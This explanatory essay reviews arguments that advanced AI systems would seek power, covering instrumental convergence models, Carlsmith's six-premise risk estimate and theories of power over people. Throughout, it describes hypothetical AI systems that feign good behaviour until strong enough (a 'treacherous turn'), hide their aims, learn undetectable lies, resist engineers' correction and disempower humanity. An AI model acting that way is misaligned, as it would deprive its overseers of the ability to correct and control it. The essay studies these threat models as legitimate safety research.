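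The disagreement depends on which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Suppose Marian gives a blue wall a utility of 10 and any other wall 0, and she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing if she presses the button. By her goal on the first day, pressing is worth 9 and not pressing 0. A standard expected utility maximiser judges later outcomes by its present utilities, so it would press. An agent that judged each day's results by that day's goal would see no loss in letting the goal go. Another commenter observes that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals.

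The critic seems to be right about expected utility maximisers. In the discussion, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. He claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and he allows that a machine might preserve its goals for other reasons. The exchange gives an agent no reason to care about stable goals that doesn't depend on how it judges the future.

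### Gallow's three biases

Gallow asked, without first defining power, what instrumental rationality alone would lead Sia to choose if its desires were random. His model gives each complete history of the world a number for how well that history would satisfy Sia. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average by any given amount as below it. A history includes Sia's own actions, so two different actions never lead to the same history. The model therefore allows for a machine that would rather keep calculating π than stop to take over the world, even if a takeover would give it more digits later.

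In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. With n actions, the probability that Sia chooses any particular one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three actions. Gallow says that Sia is biased towards an action if the probability of choosing it is above 1/n, and he finds three such biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Gallow also assumes here that the desires follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome and each of two others leads to a coin toss between two further outcomes. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two utilities, so it tends to be closer to the middle than the utility of a single outcome. The certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of the three, at about 37 per cent compared with 32 per cent for each coin toss, and also more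 likely to be the worst. In general, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes.

Suppose an agent, Sia, can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes a and b, or change its desires, after which it will choose a. If Sia cares only about the prizes, then half the time it prefers b and keeps its desires, and half the time it prefers a and does not mind the change. If Sia also cares about the change itself, it has three histories to rank: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If every ranking is equally likely, keeping its desires is best two times out of three. In a forum reply, Gallow added that this is a bias against changing desires, and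 that an agent that dies has neither changed its desires nor kept them.

Each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, only one of its ten plans takes a prize on the first day, so Sia has a 90 per cent chance of waiting, which keeps the other nine prizes available. A resolute Sia compares the ten plans, while a sophisticated Sia compares the first day's prize with the best of the other nine.

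In Gallow's model, the biases towards keeping desires and towards having more choices both arise because the best of several random numbers is usually higher than a single one. An agent that changes its desires is left with the one history its new desires will choose. This fits the idea that a change of goals takes options away from the present self.

Gallow thinks desire preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and he thinks his three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. A bias can make one choice more likely than another while both remain improbable. For example, a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. The size of a bias also depends on the decision, hence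 the gap between 37 and 90 per cent. Gallow did not assign probabilities to the decisions a machine might face, so he could not say how strong the biases would be in practice.

### Getting into a better position

A forum commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that none of his models include actions like gathering resources or improving technology. The commenter argued that convergent goals put an agent in a better position to act later, and a one-off choice has no later actions to prepare for. Gallow answered that a resolute agent in effect makes one choice among complete plans, so his results still apply, and Sia, the agent in his models, is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

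The reader replied that what matters is whether plans that begin by improving technology are more likely to be the best ones. They can be, even if any two individual plans are evenly matched.

Suppose Sia has ten moves to turn a dial that starts at 0. Each move turns it one notch up or down, but Sia can spend the first move fitting a lever that makes each of the other nine turn it three notches. The dial can reach 10 in either direction without the lever and 27 with it. If Sia wants the dial as close as possible to some random point between −27 and 27, the best plan starts with the lever about 61 per cent of the time. But if Sia cares independently about every exact sequence of moves, as in Gallow's model, the lever has no advantage. Of the possible sequences, 512 start with the lever, 512 with a turn up and 512 with a turn down, so each first move has a one in three chance of being best.

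Gallow and his critic disagree mainly about what agents are likely to want. Other readers of the draft found it implausible that we could learn nothing about how much an agent likes one history from how much it likes a very similar one. They seem to be right, since someone who wants the dial at 27 will seldom care how it got there. When goals are about results, a better position is useful more often than not, and resources and technology count as forms of power. As with Thorstad's Dreamland, this conclusion depends on an assumption about what agents want.

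### Options without control

In the same exchange, Gallow acknowledged that two of the biases he describes can conflict. More plans begin with a step that leads to further choices, but those plans tend to leave more to chance. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

An agent can also have more options and less control, as with the eight university lotteries. Suppose the woman can either choose between the bakery and the university, and be certain of getting the one she picks, or choose one of three lotteries over all her plans. One lottery gives the bakery a 34 per cent chance and the other two plans 33 per cent each. The other two lotteries favour the university and her sister's town in the same way. The lotteries give her three options instead of two, but her choice among them changes the chance of any plan by at most one percentage point.

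Counting options ranks the lotteries above the sure choice. Tarsney's relations do not rank them, because neither set of lotteries contains the other, even after relabelling. If the utilities of the three plans are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the sure choice is worth 0.67 on average and the lotteries 0.50. About five agents in six then prefer the sure choice. The rest prefer the sister's town strongly enough to choose a one in three chance of it over none.

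An item on the lists may add options, control or both. The weather forecast gave the woman more control over the result without giving her anything new to sell. Money may add an option, such as a degree she could not otherwise afford, or make an existing plan more reliable.

### How many drives remain

Bostrom's five instrumental goals reduce to two, gaining power and keeping one's final goals. Survival, knowledge, technology and resources are all forms of power because they are useful for the same reason, which is that they give an agent more options or more control, though agents will disagree about how to trade options against control. Keeping one's final goals is separate because it concerns what an agent's power will be used for, not how much power it has. Only agents that judge the future by their present goals have a reason to do this.

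Keeping one's goals and gaining power can also conflict. Suppose an uncle leaves the woman a million euros on condition that she takes the drug that would make her want the bakery. By any measure that ignores her goals, she would become far more powerful. But she now wants to study, and after taking the drug she would spend the money on a bakery, so she has good reason to turn it down.

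## Why did power-seeking become the central premise in arguments about AI risk?

Omohundro's chess robot does harm by taking what it can use, without wanting power over anyone. Accounts of AI risk written since about 2020 often claim instead that advanced AI systems would actively try to gain power, including power over people, and would resist attempts to take it back. The change seems to have two causes. The older argument worked best for a machine that became overwhelmingly capable in one jump, and critics had begun to doubt that this would happen. The claim about power also explained more clearly why people could not simply repair a faulty system.

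### Harm from indifference

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal arguments into a mathematical model. They wanted to answer people who expected advanced machines to leave humanity in peace. Some of these people thought the universe has so many resources that a machine would have no reason to compete for ours. Others thought machines would behave well because they would benefit from trade and cooperation.

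In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and people might live in one of them. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them, and with more resources the agent can do more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds these up. It is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every possible state of that region.

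Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where people live and can get resources there without permanently using any up. Suppose also that these resources would let it do better elsewhere than it ever could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy then involves taking resources from that region. An agent that cares a little about the region does the same, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

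They illustrated this with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells containing a 1, a 0 or an X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 1 or a 0, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent's favoured region contains three 0s and the people's region contains 1, 0 and 1. If the agent leaves the people's cells alone, it has to burn one of its own 0s to turn another into a 1, and it ends up with a single 1. If it burns all three of the people's cells, it ends up with three. Burning them gains the agent 2, so it would still burn some of them even if doing so could lose it as much as 1.5.

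The people's region would not be safe even if the agent cared strongly about it. The agent would rearrange the region to suit its own values and burn whatever was left over, and the inhabitants would be content only if they happened to share those values.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded that the abundance of energy in space does not refute Omohundro's argument. An agent can collect energy both in space and on earth, so one would have to show that stripping the earth uses more resources than it yields. They thought this implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent in their model trades with people only while it gains more from trade than it would from force. Trade might therefore protect people from a machine about as strong as they are, but not from one much stronger than all of them together.

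The model does little to explain how a machine would become so strong. It assumes that the agent finds the best available strategy, and it includes no rivals of similar ability unless they are treated as part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged these limits, and also that their theorems would look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. But one step in their reasoning pointed towards later work. They argued that resources, including technology and the means of reaching other regions, are never a disadvantage because they can only increase an agent's freedom of action. That is close to defining power by the options an agent has, although their theorems are about resources.

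### Doubts about a sudden jump

In 2018 and 2019, people who worked on AI risk began to question how the argument fitted together. Garfinkel (2018) made a case for "measured skepticism" in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists. Adamczewski (2019) gave the fullest account of the problem in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, and credited Garfinkel with many of the ideas.

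Adamczewski examined Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book located the danger in the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. But Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe was likely also relied on a sudden jump in the abilities of one system. Adamczewski found that three steps of the argument depended on it:

- One system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If abilities grow gradually, rivals will be close behind.
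- Designers cannot solve the alignment problem by trial and error. With gradual progress, they could learn from the failures of weaker systems.
- A system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, which Bostrom called a "treacherous turn". With gradual progress, less able systems would try the same trick and get caught.

By 2019 several writers no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still thought misaligned systems were the problem, but they expected human values to lose influence gradually as such systems spread through the economy. Others worried that criminals and dictators would use AI, or that AI would make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments were mostly less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it was often unclear which of them had led a given person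 to work on AI risk.

His complaint was reasonable, since someone who expects catastrophe because a single machine will suddenly leap ahead, and then stops believing in the leap, ought to become less confident or find another argument. A commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* pointed out that the original argument depended on a gap in ability between the strongest AI system and the next strongest, whereas the version without a jump depends only on a gap between AI systems and people. But the commenter also noted a difficulty with the later version, that people might correct misaligned systems while they were still weak.

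### How would a machine come to have power?

*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) rebuilt the case for AI risk on four premises: people will create AI systems more intelligent than themselves, these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with humanity's, and they will therefore gain power and control. Bostrom had mentioned power mostly in his warnings, but Ngo made it the last step of the argument and asked how a machine might gain it.

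Ngo distinguished three routes to power. A system might pursue power because it helps with other goals, or because training had given it a desire for power itself. Or it might gain power without aiming at it, for example because people handed it over. Most of the debate had been about the first, instrumental route, and so was most of Ngo's discussion. He did not define power, but thought that Bostrom's examples, such as acquiring resources and developing technology, described well enough what he meant.

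Ngo was more cautious than Omohundro about which systems would seek power. He argued that the usefulness of resources and survival makes an agent dangerous only if its goals are large enough to benefit from them, and if it pursues them even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Such an agent must understand that it is part of the world, consider long and varied plans, and choose between them by their consequences. It must also care about effects that are far away or far in the future, act as a unified whole, and adapt when circumstances change. These traits come in degrees, and a very intelligent system could lack some of them. For example, a system that only answers questions might understand the world better than any human without ever planning to change it.

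People took control of the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further. Evolution also gave people a direct appetite for power, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from reasoning about what power is good for. Still, Ngo thought companies would be drawn to systems with long-range goals, because tasks such as running a business require them.

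Ngo's question made it more pressing to define power. Turner and colleagues had been circulating drafts of their theorems, which included a formal definition, since 2019. Carlsmith describes power briefly and refers readers to these drafts for a more formal version.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith tried to state a complete argument for catastrophe and estimated how likely each step was. The argument covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion, and that plan with a model of the world good enough to represent what they would gain from power. A Go program plans ahead, but it does not qualify because its model covers only the board.

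The table gives his six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
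| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had doubts about premise 2 because companies might get the same work done with collections of specialised programs that never plan strategically. On premise 3, he thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any physically possible circumstances. But a company only needs its system to behave well in the situations it will actually meet, and he was much less sure how difficult that would be. The damage in premise 4 is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected earlier,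 smaller incidents to alert people, but he did not expect every developer to be careful. Even damage on that scale would be far from the end of human control, so he put the probability of premise 5 below one half.

Carlsmith cautioned readers against putting much weight on his estimate of about 5 per cent. With low or high estimates for the separate premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his own best guess moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. People may hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, which would tend to lower the product as premises are added. He therefore also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. He regarded the product as a lower bound because catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false.

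In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. He did not revise the probabilities of the separate premises, but fairly modest changes would produce such a figure. For example, raising premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 60 per cent gives a total of 11.6 per cent. Progress in AI since 2021 bears mostly on the first two premises, and treating both as certain while keeping his other figures gives 9.9 per cent.

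### Malfunction and opposition

The convergence thesis supports the third of the six premises but is not itself a premise. It explains why a system with faulty goals would be likely to seek power as well. In Carlsmith's version, if a capable and strategically aware planner pursues the wrong objectives in some circumstances, we should by default also expect it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

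Carlsmith explained the danger of power-seeking with the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid. In certain storms, a mistake in the system's objectives makes it supply town A but not town B. Town B may suffer badly, but engineers can find the mistake and correct it. Suppose instead that the system broke into other computers so that it could plan better for town A, or prevented the engineers from taking back control of the grid. The engineers would then have to defeat the system to repair it. Carlsmith counted only this second kind of behaviour as power-seeking, and he thought it much more dangerous.

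An intelligent system that wanted to keep its power would adapt to whatever people tried against it. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. Germs and computer viruses are more like such a system, because evolution or programmers have shaped them to reproduce, but they do not plan.

This distinction gives the argument a reason to expect unlimited harm. A system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its present power allows, and it will not resist when people step in. Carlsmith found it hard to see how such a problem could grow until humanity could not recover. That seems right for a system running an electricity grid, but it is less reassuring for one that already controls weapons, where a single malfunction could be irreversible. Ngo's third route to power, in which people give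 AI systems power, leads to this situation.

The distinction between malfunction and opposition leaves room for most of the older argument. An agent that strips the earth out of indifference is also gathering resources in ways its designers did not intend, so Carlsmith would count it as seeking power. He could also do without several of the older assumptions. His systems need not maximise a utility function, since planning is enough. Nor did he assume any of the dramatic kinds of progress that earlier writers had emphasised, which he listed separately because people tend to run them together:

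- Abilities rise very quickly.
- They rise much faster than past trends would suggest.
- One group or system ends up far ahead of everyone else.
- AI systems speed up AI research, which speeds it up again, until progress explodes.
- One particular system repeatedly improves itself.

Any of these would affect how much time people have to react, but Carlsmith thought that serious danger could arise without them. His premise 5 also doesn't require a single dominant machine, as Bostrom's scenario did. It requires only that humans lose power, which could happen while many AI systems compete with one another and make and break alliances. Carlsmith compared this to the situation of chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans even though no one person or government rules the world.

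### Had the argument changed?

Carlsmith replied to Adamczewski and Garfinkel in a footnote that he could see some shift in places, but that for him and various people he knew, the basic idea had stayed much the same. Advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were faulty, they might by default have reasons to disempower humans. He thought the sudden jump had never been essential to this idea.

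This describes the idea fairly, but it does not settle Adamczewski's complaint about the steps from the idea to the conclusion. Garfinkel later summed up the difficulty by observing that if progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should notice the danger well before it becomes catastrophic. Under the old argument, they would have no time to notice. Carlsmith needed a new answer, which he gave in his discussion of "warning shots", early cases in which weaker systems seek power and get caught.

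Carlsmith expected warning shots and thought they would help, but he gave reasons for not relying on them. Developers who notice a problem may still fail to fix it. Punishing a system for lying, for example, may teach it to tell only the lies that nobody will detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so incidents might become rarer even if the systems' goals had not improved, and people might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away. Some developers would also press on for profit or advantage, which would put pressure on the cautious ones to follow. Carlsmith compared this with climate change, where emissions continued even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about the problem by the 1980s.

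Two of these points depend on what premise 3 says about AI systems. If a system merely contained mistakes, finding them would usually help to correct them. Only a system with some reason to hide its aims gets harder to correct as it becomes more intelligent. So by making power-seeking central, Carlsmith could explain why trial and error might fail even without a sudden jump. The third point, about careless developers, would apply to any profitable but dangerous technology.

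Dropping the jump also made the argument depend on more claims. If a machine leaps far ahead in a day, governments and companies have no time to react, so their behaviour hardly matters. If progress is gradual, their behaviour matters a great deal, and the argument has to include claims about competition between developers and how well they would respond to incidents. Carlsmith's doubts about these claims are a large part of why he assigned 65 per cent to premise 4 and 40 per cent to premise 5.

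### A claim about how systems turn out

Carlsmith's convergence thesis is an empirical claim, so it might not hold for real systems, and training is one possible reason. Developers will strongly discourage any power-seeking they can see, which might train a system never to consider such plans, even while it still planned for the wrong ends. Carlsmith said this would be "great news" if it were easy to achieve, but he doubted that it would be.

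Garfinkel suggested to Carlsmith that people rarely think of murder as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith replied that murder is seldom in their interest, because most people hate the idea and would face prison and disgrace. He suspected that people who had no such scruples and lived somewhere lawless would consider murder more often. If so, people disregard murder only as long as they have reasons to, and an AI system with the wrong objectives might not share those reasons.

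Carlsmith also imagined systems whose objectives were wrong but still ruled out unauthorised power. The grid manager, for example, might favour town A but strongly prefer not to exceed its authority. He thought building a system with this one safe preference would be about as difficult as building one with good objectives overall. That is debatable, because a general respect for authority seems simpler to describe than everything people value. However, describing a preference is easier than making sure training has instilled it.

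Carlsmith listed this part of the argument among those most likely to mislead. The prediction that a system will seek power works only if the system plans well and consistently enough for us to predict its behavior from its objectives and knowledge. Someone could define "planning" loosely to argue that future systems will plan, then strictly to argue that they will seek power. He admitted that his definitions might not keep the two senses apart. In later work, covered below, he examined more closely when an AI system would have sufficient reason to seek power.

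### How later writers state the argument

The change soon reached philosophy journals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the arguments for catastrophic risk and chose the Problem of Power-Seeking and the Singularity Hypothesis as the two most influential. The Singularity Hypothesis holds that human-level AI systems would soon lead to far more capable ones. In *Superintelligence*, this rapid increase in ability was part of the route to catastrophe. They treated it separately, as one reason among several to expect systems that could get the power they seek.

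Their survey also described other ways AI systems could succeed. People can copy software cheaply, so there might soon be very many capable systems, which could take control together even if none was exceptionally intelligent. People might also give up power willingly, for example when an army lets AI systems control its drones. The survey described survival, self-improvement and the acquisition of resources as power-seeking subgoals, but Bales and his co-authors called these a heterogeneous group and noted that critics might refute the claim about one without refuting the others. For instance, an AI system might choose not to improve itself if it could not be sure of controlling its successor's goals.

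They added that the convergence thesis could be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the systems people build, because developers' intentions, training data and technical limits will narrow the range of goals. They recommended that both sides pay more attention to which goals are likely. Carlsmith's argument depends less on random goals than the theorems of Turner and colleagues do, but it too would be stronger with evidence about the goals that training produces.

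By now the argument was usually called "the argument from power-seeking," and Carlsmith's six premises were its standard text. Thorstad used that name in *What power seeking theorems do not show* and took the premises as a leading formulation, though he disputed how far the mathematical models support the argument. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also starts from the six premises, treating the first two as a claim about what advanced systems will be like and the other four as a claim about what they will do.

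A writer can accept that AI systems would want power and still doubt that they would destroy us. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compared AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about the people who live in them. An AI system might likewise desire power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. The comparison is a better argument against extinction than against premise 5, since powerful states have often taken away the independence of weaker ones without killing their inhabitants.

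Soares still argues mainly from indifference. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies less on a general drive for power than on the separate subgoals and on the prospect that a superintelligent machine would have no particular reason to keep humans alive. This argument resembles his 2016 model, and it sets a different requirement for AI safety than Carlsmith's does. Carlsmith would be satisfied with a machine that stops when told to, for as long as it kept doing so. But by the reasoning of the 2016 model, people who let a machine reshape the world without supervision are safe only if it values what they value.

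Some writers who take the risk seriously do not rely on machines seeking power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argued that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give people, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. In his view, many people find a rogue machine implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential threat. An AI system that never sought power for itself could still help a small group design a devastating weapon. Carlsmith left such cases out of his estimate because the system in them does what its users want.

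## How does power over people differ from power over nature?

Carlsmith's argument moves from AI systems gaining power to humanity losing it. The second does not automatically follow from the first, because power in the sense of the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes need not involve anyone else. A woman alone on an island gains power when she learns to fish, and nobody loses any. Whether people lose power when machines gain it depends on how the ability to do things is connected with power over people, and on what happens when several agents with their own plans share a world.

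### Power to and power over

In *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished "power over" from "power to" by looking at how people use the word. We say that a landlord has power over his tenants, and also that someone has the power to do something. Pitkin observed that power over is a relation, so it requires another person, whereas someone may have the power to do something alone. For example, a person can swim across a lake without involving anyone else, though she can't change a law that way.

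The best-known definitions of power in sociology and political science are about power over people. In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship could carry out his will even against resistance, whatever that probability rested on. Weber thought that almost any personal quality or situation could put someone in this position, which made the concept too shapeless for his purposes. He preferred to study domination, the probability that a given group of people will obey a particular command.

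In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get her to do something she would not otherwise do. He measured this as the difference between two probabilities. Suppose a landlord wants his tenant, a baker, to stop baking at night. There is a 10 per cent chance that she would stop anyway, and an 80 per cent chance if he threatened to end her lease. His power over her in this matter is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. Dahl stressed that such a number means little unless one also states its scope. The landlord may have no power over whom she marries, and if another man can influence her marriage but not her working hours, Dahl's measure does not show which of the two has more power over her.

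By Dahl's measure, the landlord also has no power over a tenant who already wants to stop baking at night. The British political theorist Steven Lukes thought this measure overlooked the most effective kind of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that people can prevail over others by winning open disputes, as Dahl described, by keeping an issue off the agenda, or by shaping what others want so that they never object. He cited Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949, but Gary, where a single company dominated, waited until 1962. The company hardly needed to act, because its reputation discouraged people from raising the subject. In the second edition (2005), Lukes admitted that he had originally described only the exercise of power, and only power over others.

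Dahl's definition also leaves out people who suffer without doing anything differently. A company that poisons a town's wells has not made the townspeople do anything, but they would still say it has power over them. Power over others therefore has to include the ability to get people treated in ways they would not choose.

### Can anyone have power over nature alone?

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people exercise over others "with Nature as its instrument". His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. People who can pay may fly or listen to the wireless, but others can refuse to sell to them, and can also use aeroplanes to bomb them and the wireless to spread propaganda to them. Contraceptives give people now alive power over later generations, who have no say in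 whether they will exist. Lewis feared that a few planners would eventually use eugenics and psychology to decide what everyone after them would value.

Bales gives an example that seems to contradict Lewis. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, but so can her patients, because they are well. Power to do things can thus grow for everyone at once, but power over others cannot, because somebody must be subject to it.

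Both points can be true of the same cure. Before the researcher found it, no one could withhold it. Afterwards, if she holds the patent, patients depend on her decision, so she has gained power over them even though they are better off. Lewis was right that new abilities usually bring new ways of affecting other people, but he didn't show that those people always end up with less power than before. That depends on who controls the new ability, how many rivals offer the same thing, and whether it uses up something that others need. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, made a similar point that people who cultivate land or poison forests change the conditions in which others have to live, including people not yet born, whether or not they want to control them.

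### What changes when other agents are present?

Nature does not adjust to an agent's plans. Without a forecast, the woman with the market stall did best to bring ice cream every time, which gave her a 60 per cent chance of selling out. This made her predictable, but it did not make cold weather any more likely.

Now suppose that she sells out only if the stall next to hers is selling something different, and that the man who runs it wants her to fail. Always bringing ice cream worked well against nature, but he will soon notice the habit and bring ice cream too, and her chance of selling out will fall from 60 per cent to zero. If she instead tosses a coin every morning to decide what to bring, he cannot push her chance below one half.

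An agent that faced only nature would have no use for hiding its plans, making threats or keeping promises. Other agents can be a means to its goals, as friends and servants were in Hobbes's list of powers, or they can be obstacles or rivals for the same thing, such as a shop. Because they act on their own plans, the agent may also have reason to take something from them even if it cannot use it itself.

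An early illustration comes from OpenAI, where Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost one whenever a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. Agents could push objects around and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers had to stand still at the start, giving the hiders time to prepare.

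The agents learned by trial and error over hundreds of millions of games, and no one rewarded them for touching the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push a ramp against a shelter and climb in. About 10 million games after that, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena during their preparation time and locking them there. The seekers eventually found that they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking all the boxes too.

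In the hide-and-seek experiment, boxes and walls helped the hiders hide, but ramps did not. The hiders benefited from controlling ramps only because the seekers could use them to climb. Before the seekers learned to do that, there was no reason to list ramps among the resources useful for hiding. However, each team gained exactly what the other lost, so the result does not show that agents with unrelated goals would deny resources to each other. The hiders also need not have reasoned about the seekers' options, since training reinforced any behavior that raised their scores, including locking the ramps.

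### Can everyone have absolute power?

One person can gain the ability to bring about outcomes without anyone else losing it, although Hobbes once treated power as zero-sum. Tarsney shows this with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them could therefore be certain of getting any pizza they chose, so everyone at the table has what Tarsney calls absolute power.

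Their power comes from one another's willingness to defer. Suppose one of the friends, Tom, stops deferring and will accept only mushrooms and peppers. He still has absolute power over the toppings, but the others have lost theirs, although they have as much money and the kitchen is as well stocked as before. If a second friend then insists on anchovies, Tom loses his absolute power too. So an agent's power over a shared result depends partly on what others are disposed to do, and it can change even if the agent does nothing.

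While Tom insists on the pizza that everyone wants anyway, the others lose only options they would not have used. His stubbornness starts to matter when their tastes change. Tarsney therefore suggests that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Tom can then get his way only if the others lack the power to stop him, so in seeking power he also seeks, to some extent, to disempower them. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of exactly when disempowering other agents is useful for most goals.

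Power over others can also arise without conflict. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis warn that when programs are trained to cooperate and rewarded only for success at the task, power can become concentrated in one of them. If that program fails or starts working against the others, it can ruin the results for all of them. Because the programs share a goal, no disagreement would reveal this risk in advance. Li and Dennis argue for a training objective that also penalizes the concentration of power.

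### Models with more than one agent

The mathematical model of Turner and colleagues has only one agent with goals. Other people can appear only as part of the rules that determine what happens next. The rules can include a neighbour who always reacts in the same way, but not one who watches the agent and changes his own plans in response. The model therefore cannot show what happens when two agents want the same thing, such as the use of a room.

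*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) took a step towards a definition of power that accounts for other people. Its first example is a person working on a team project. She can achieve the best possible result for her goal if her colleagues do whatever she asks, and she gets the worst if they sabotage her. Usually they have their own goals, which partly agree with hers. The paper therefore defines a player's power as the best result she could expect, given how the other players behave, averaged over the goals she might have.

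They proved a theorem about games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is a loss for the rest. In such a game the players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only if the players are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

In the example of the two stalls, suppose the woman gets a reward of 1 if the stalls sell different things and the man gets a reward of 1 if they sell the same thing, so their rewards always add up to 1. Each has only one possible goal, so there is no need to average over goals.

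| What they usually do | Her best result against his habit | His best result against hers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| She always brings ice cream, he always brings soup | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| She always brings ice cream, he tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the top row, both the man and the woman have the power to win, even though the game has only one winner. This is possible because the man is making a mistake by bringing soup. The woman already benefits from his mistake, and he could stop making it, so the same point counts toward both her power and his. Stavrianos and Turner call the general pattern power-scarcity. As players improve and make fewer mistakes, their opponents have fewer to exploit, and the sum of the players' powers tends to fall. Stavrianos and Turner think this fits the idea that agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently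 advanced.

The theorem assumes complete opposition, the condition most favourable to that idea. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that players with identical rewards could all have as much power as possible at once, like the friends with the pizza, and that most real groups fall somewhere in between. Their players also all move at the same time, so nobody can respond to what another has just done. Because the theorem covers only agents who are already opponents, it gives no reason to expect an AI system with some unrelated goal to be an opponent.

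Harris and Suo (2022) tested unrelated goals directly in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, using a simulated maze with 31 open squares. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI system. The human first learned the best way to move for each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then kept the human's learned behavior fixed while the AI learned the best response to it for each of its own random goals. They did this because they expected a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still by comparison. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER in each of the 961 combinations of positions.

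Although the agents' goals were independent, positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. Across positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54 when they cared mostly about the next step (a discount rate of 0.1) and −0.32 when they looked far ahead (0.99). When the goals were identical, the two agents agreed perfectly about which positions were good.

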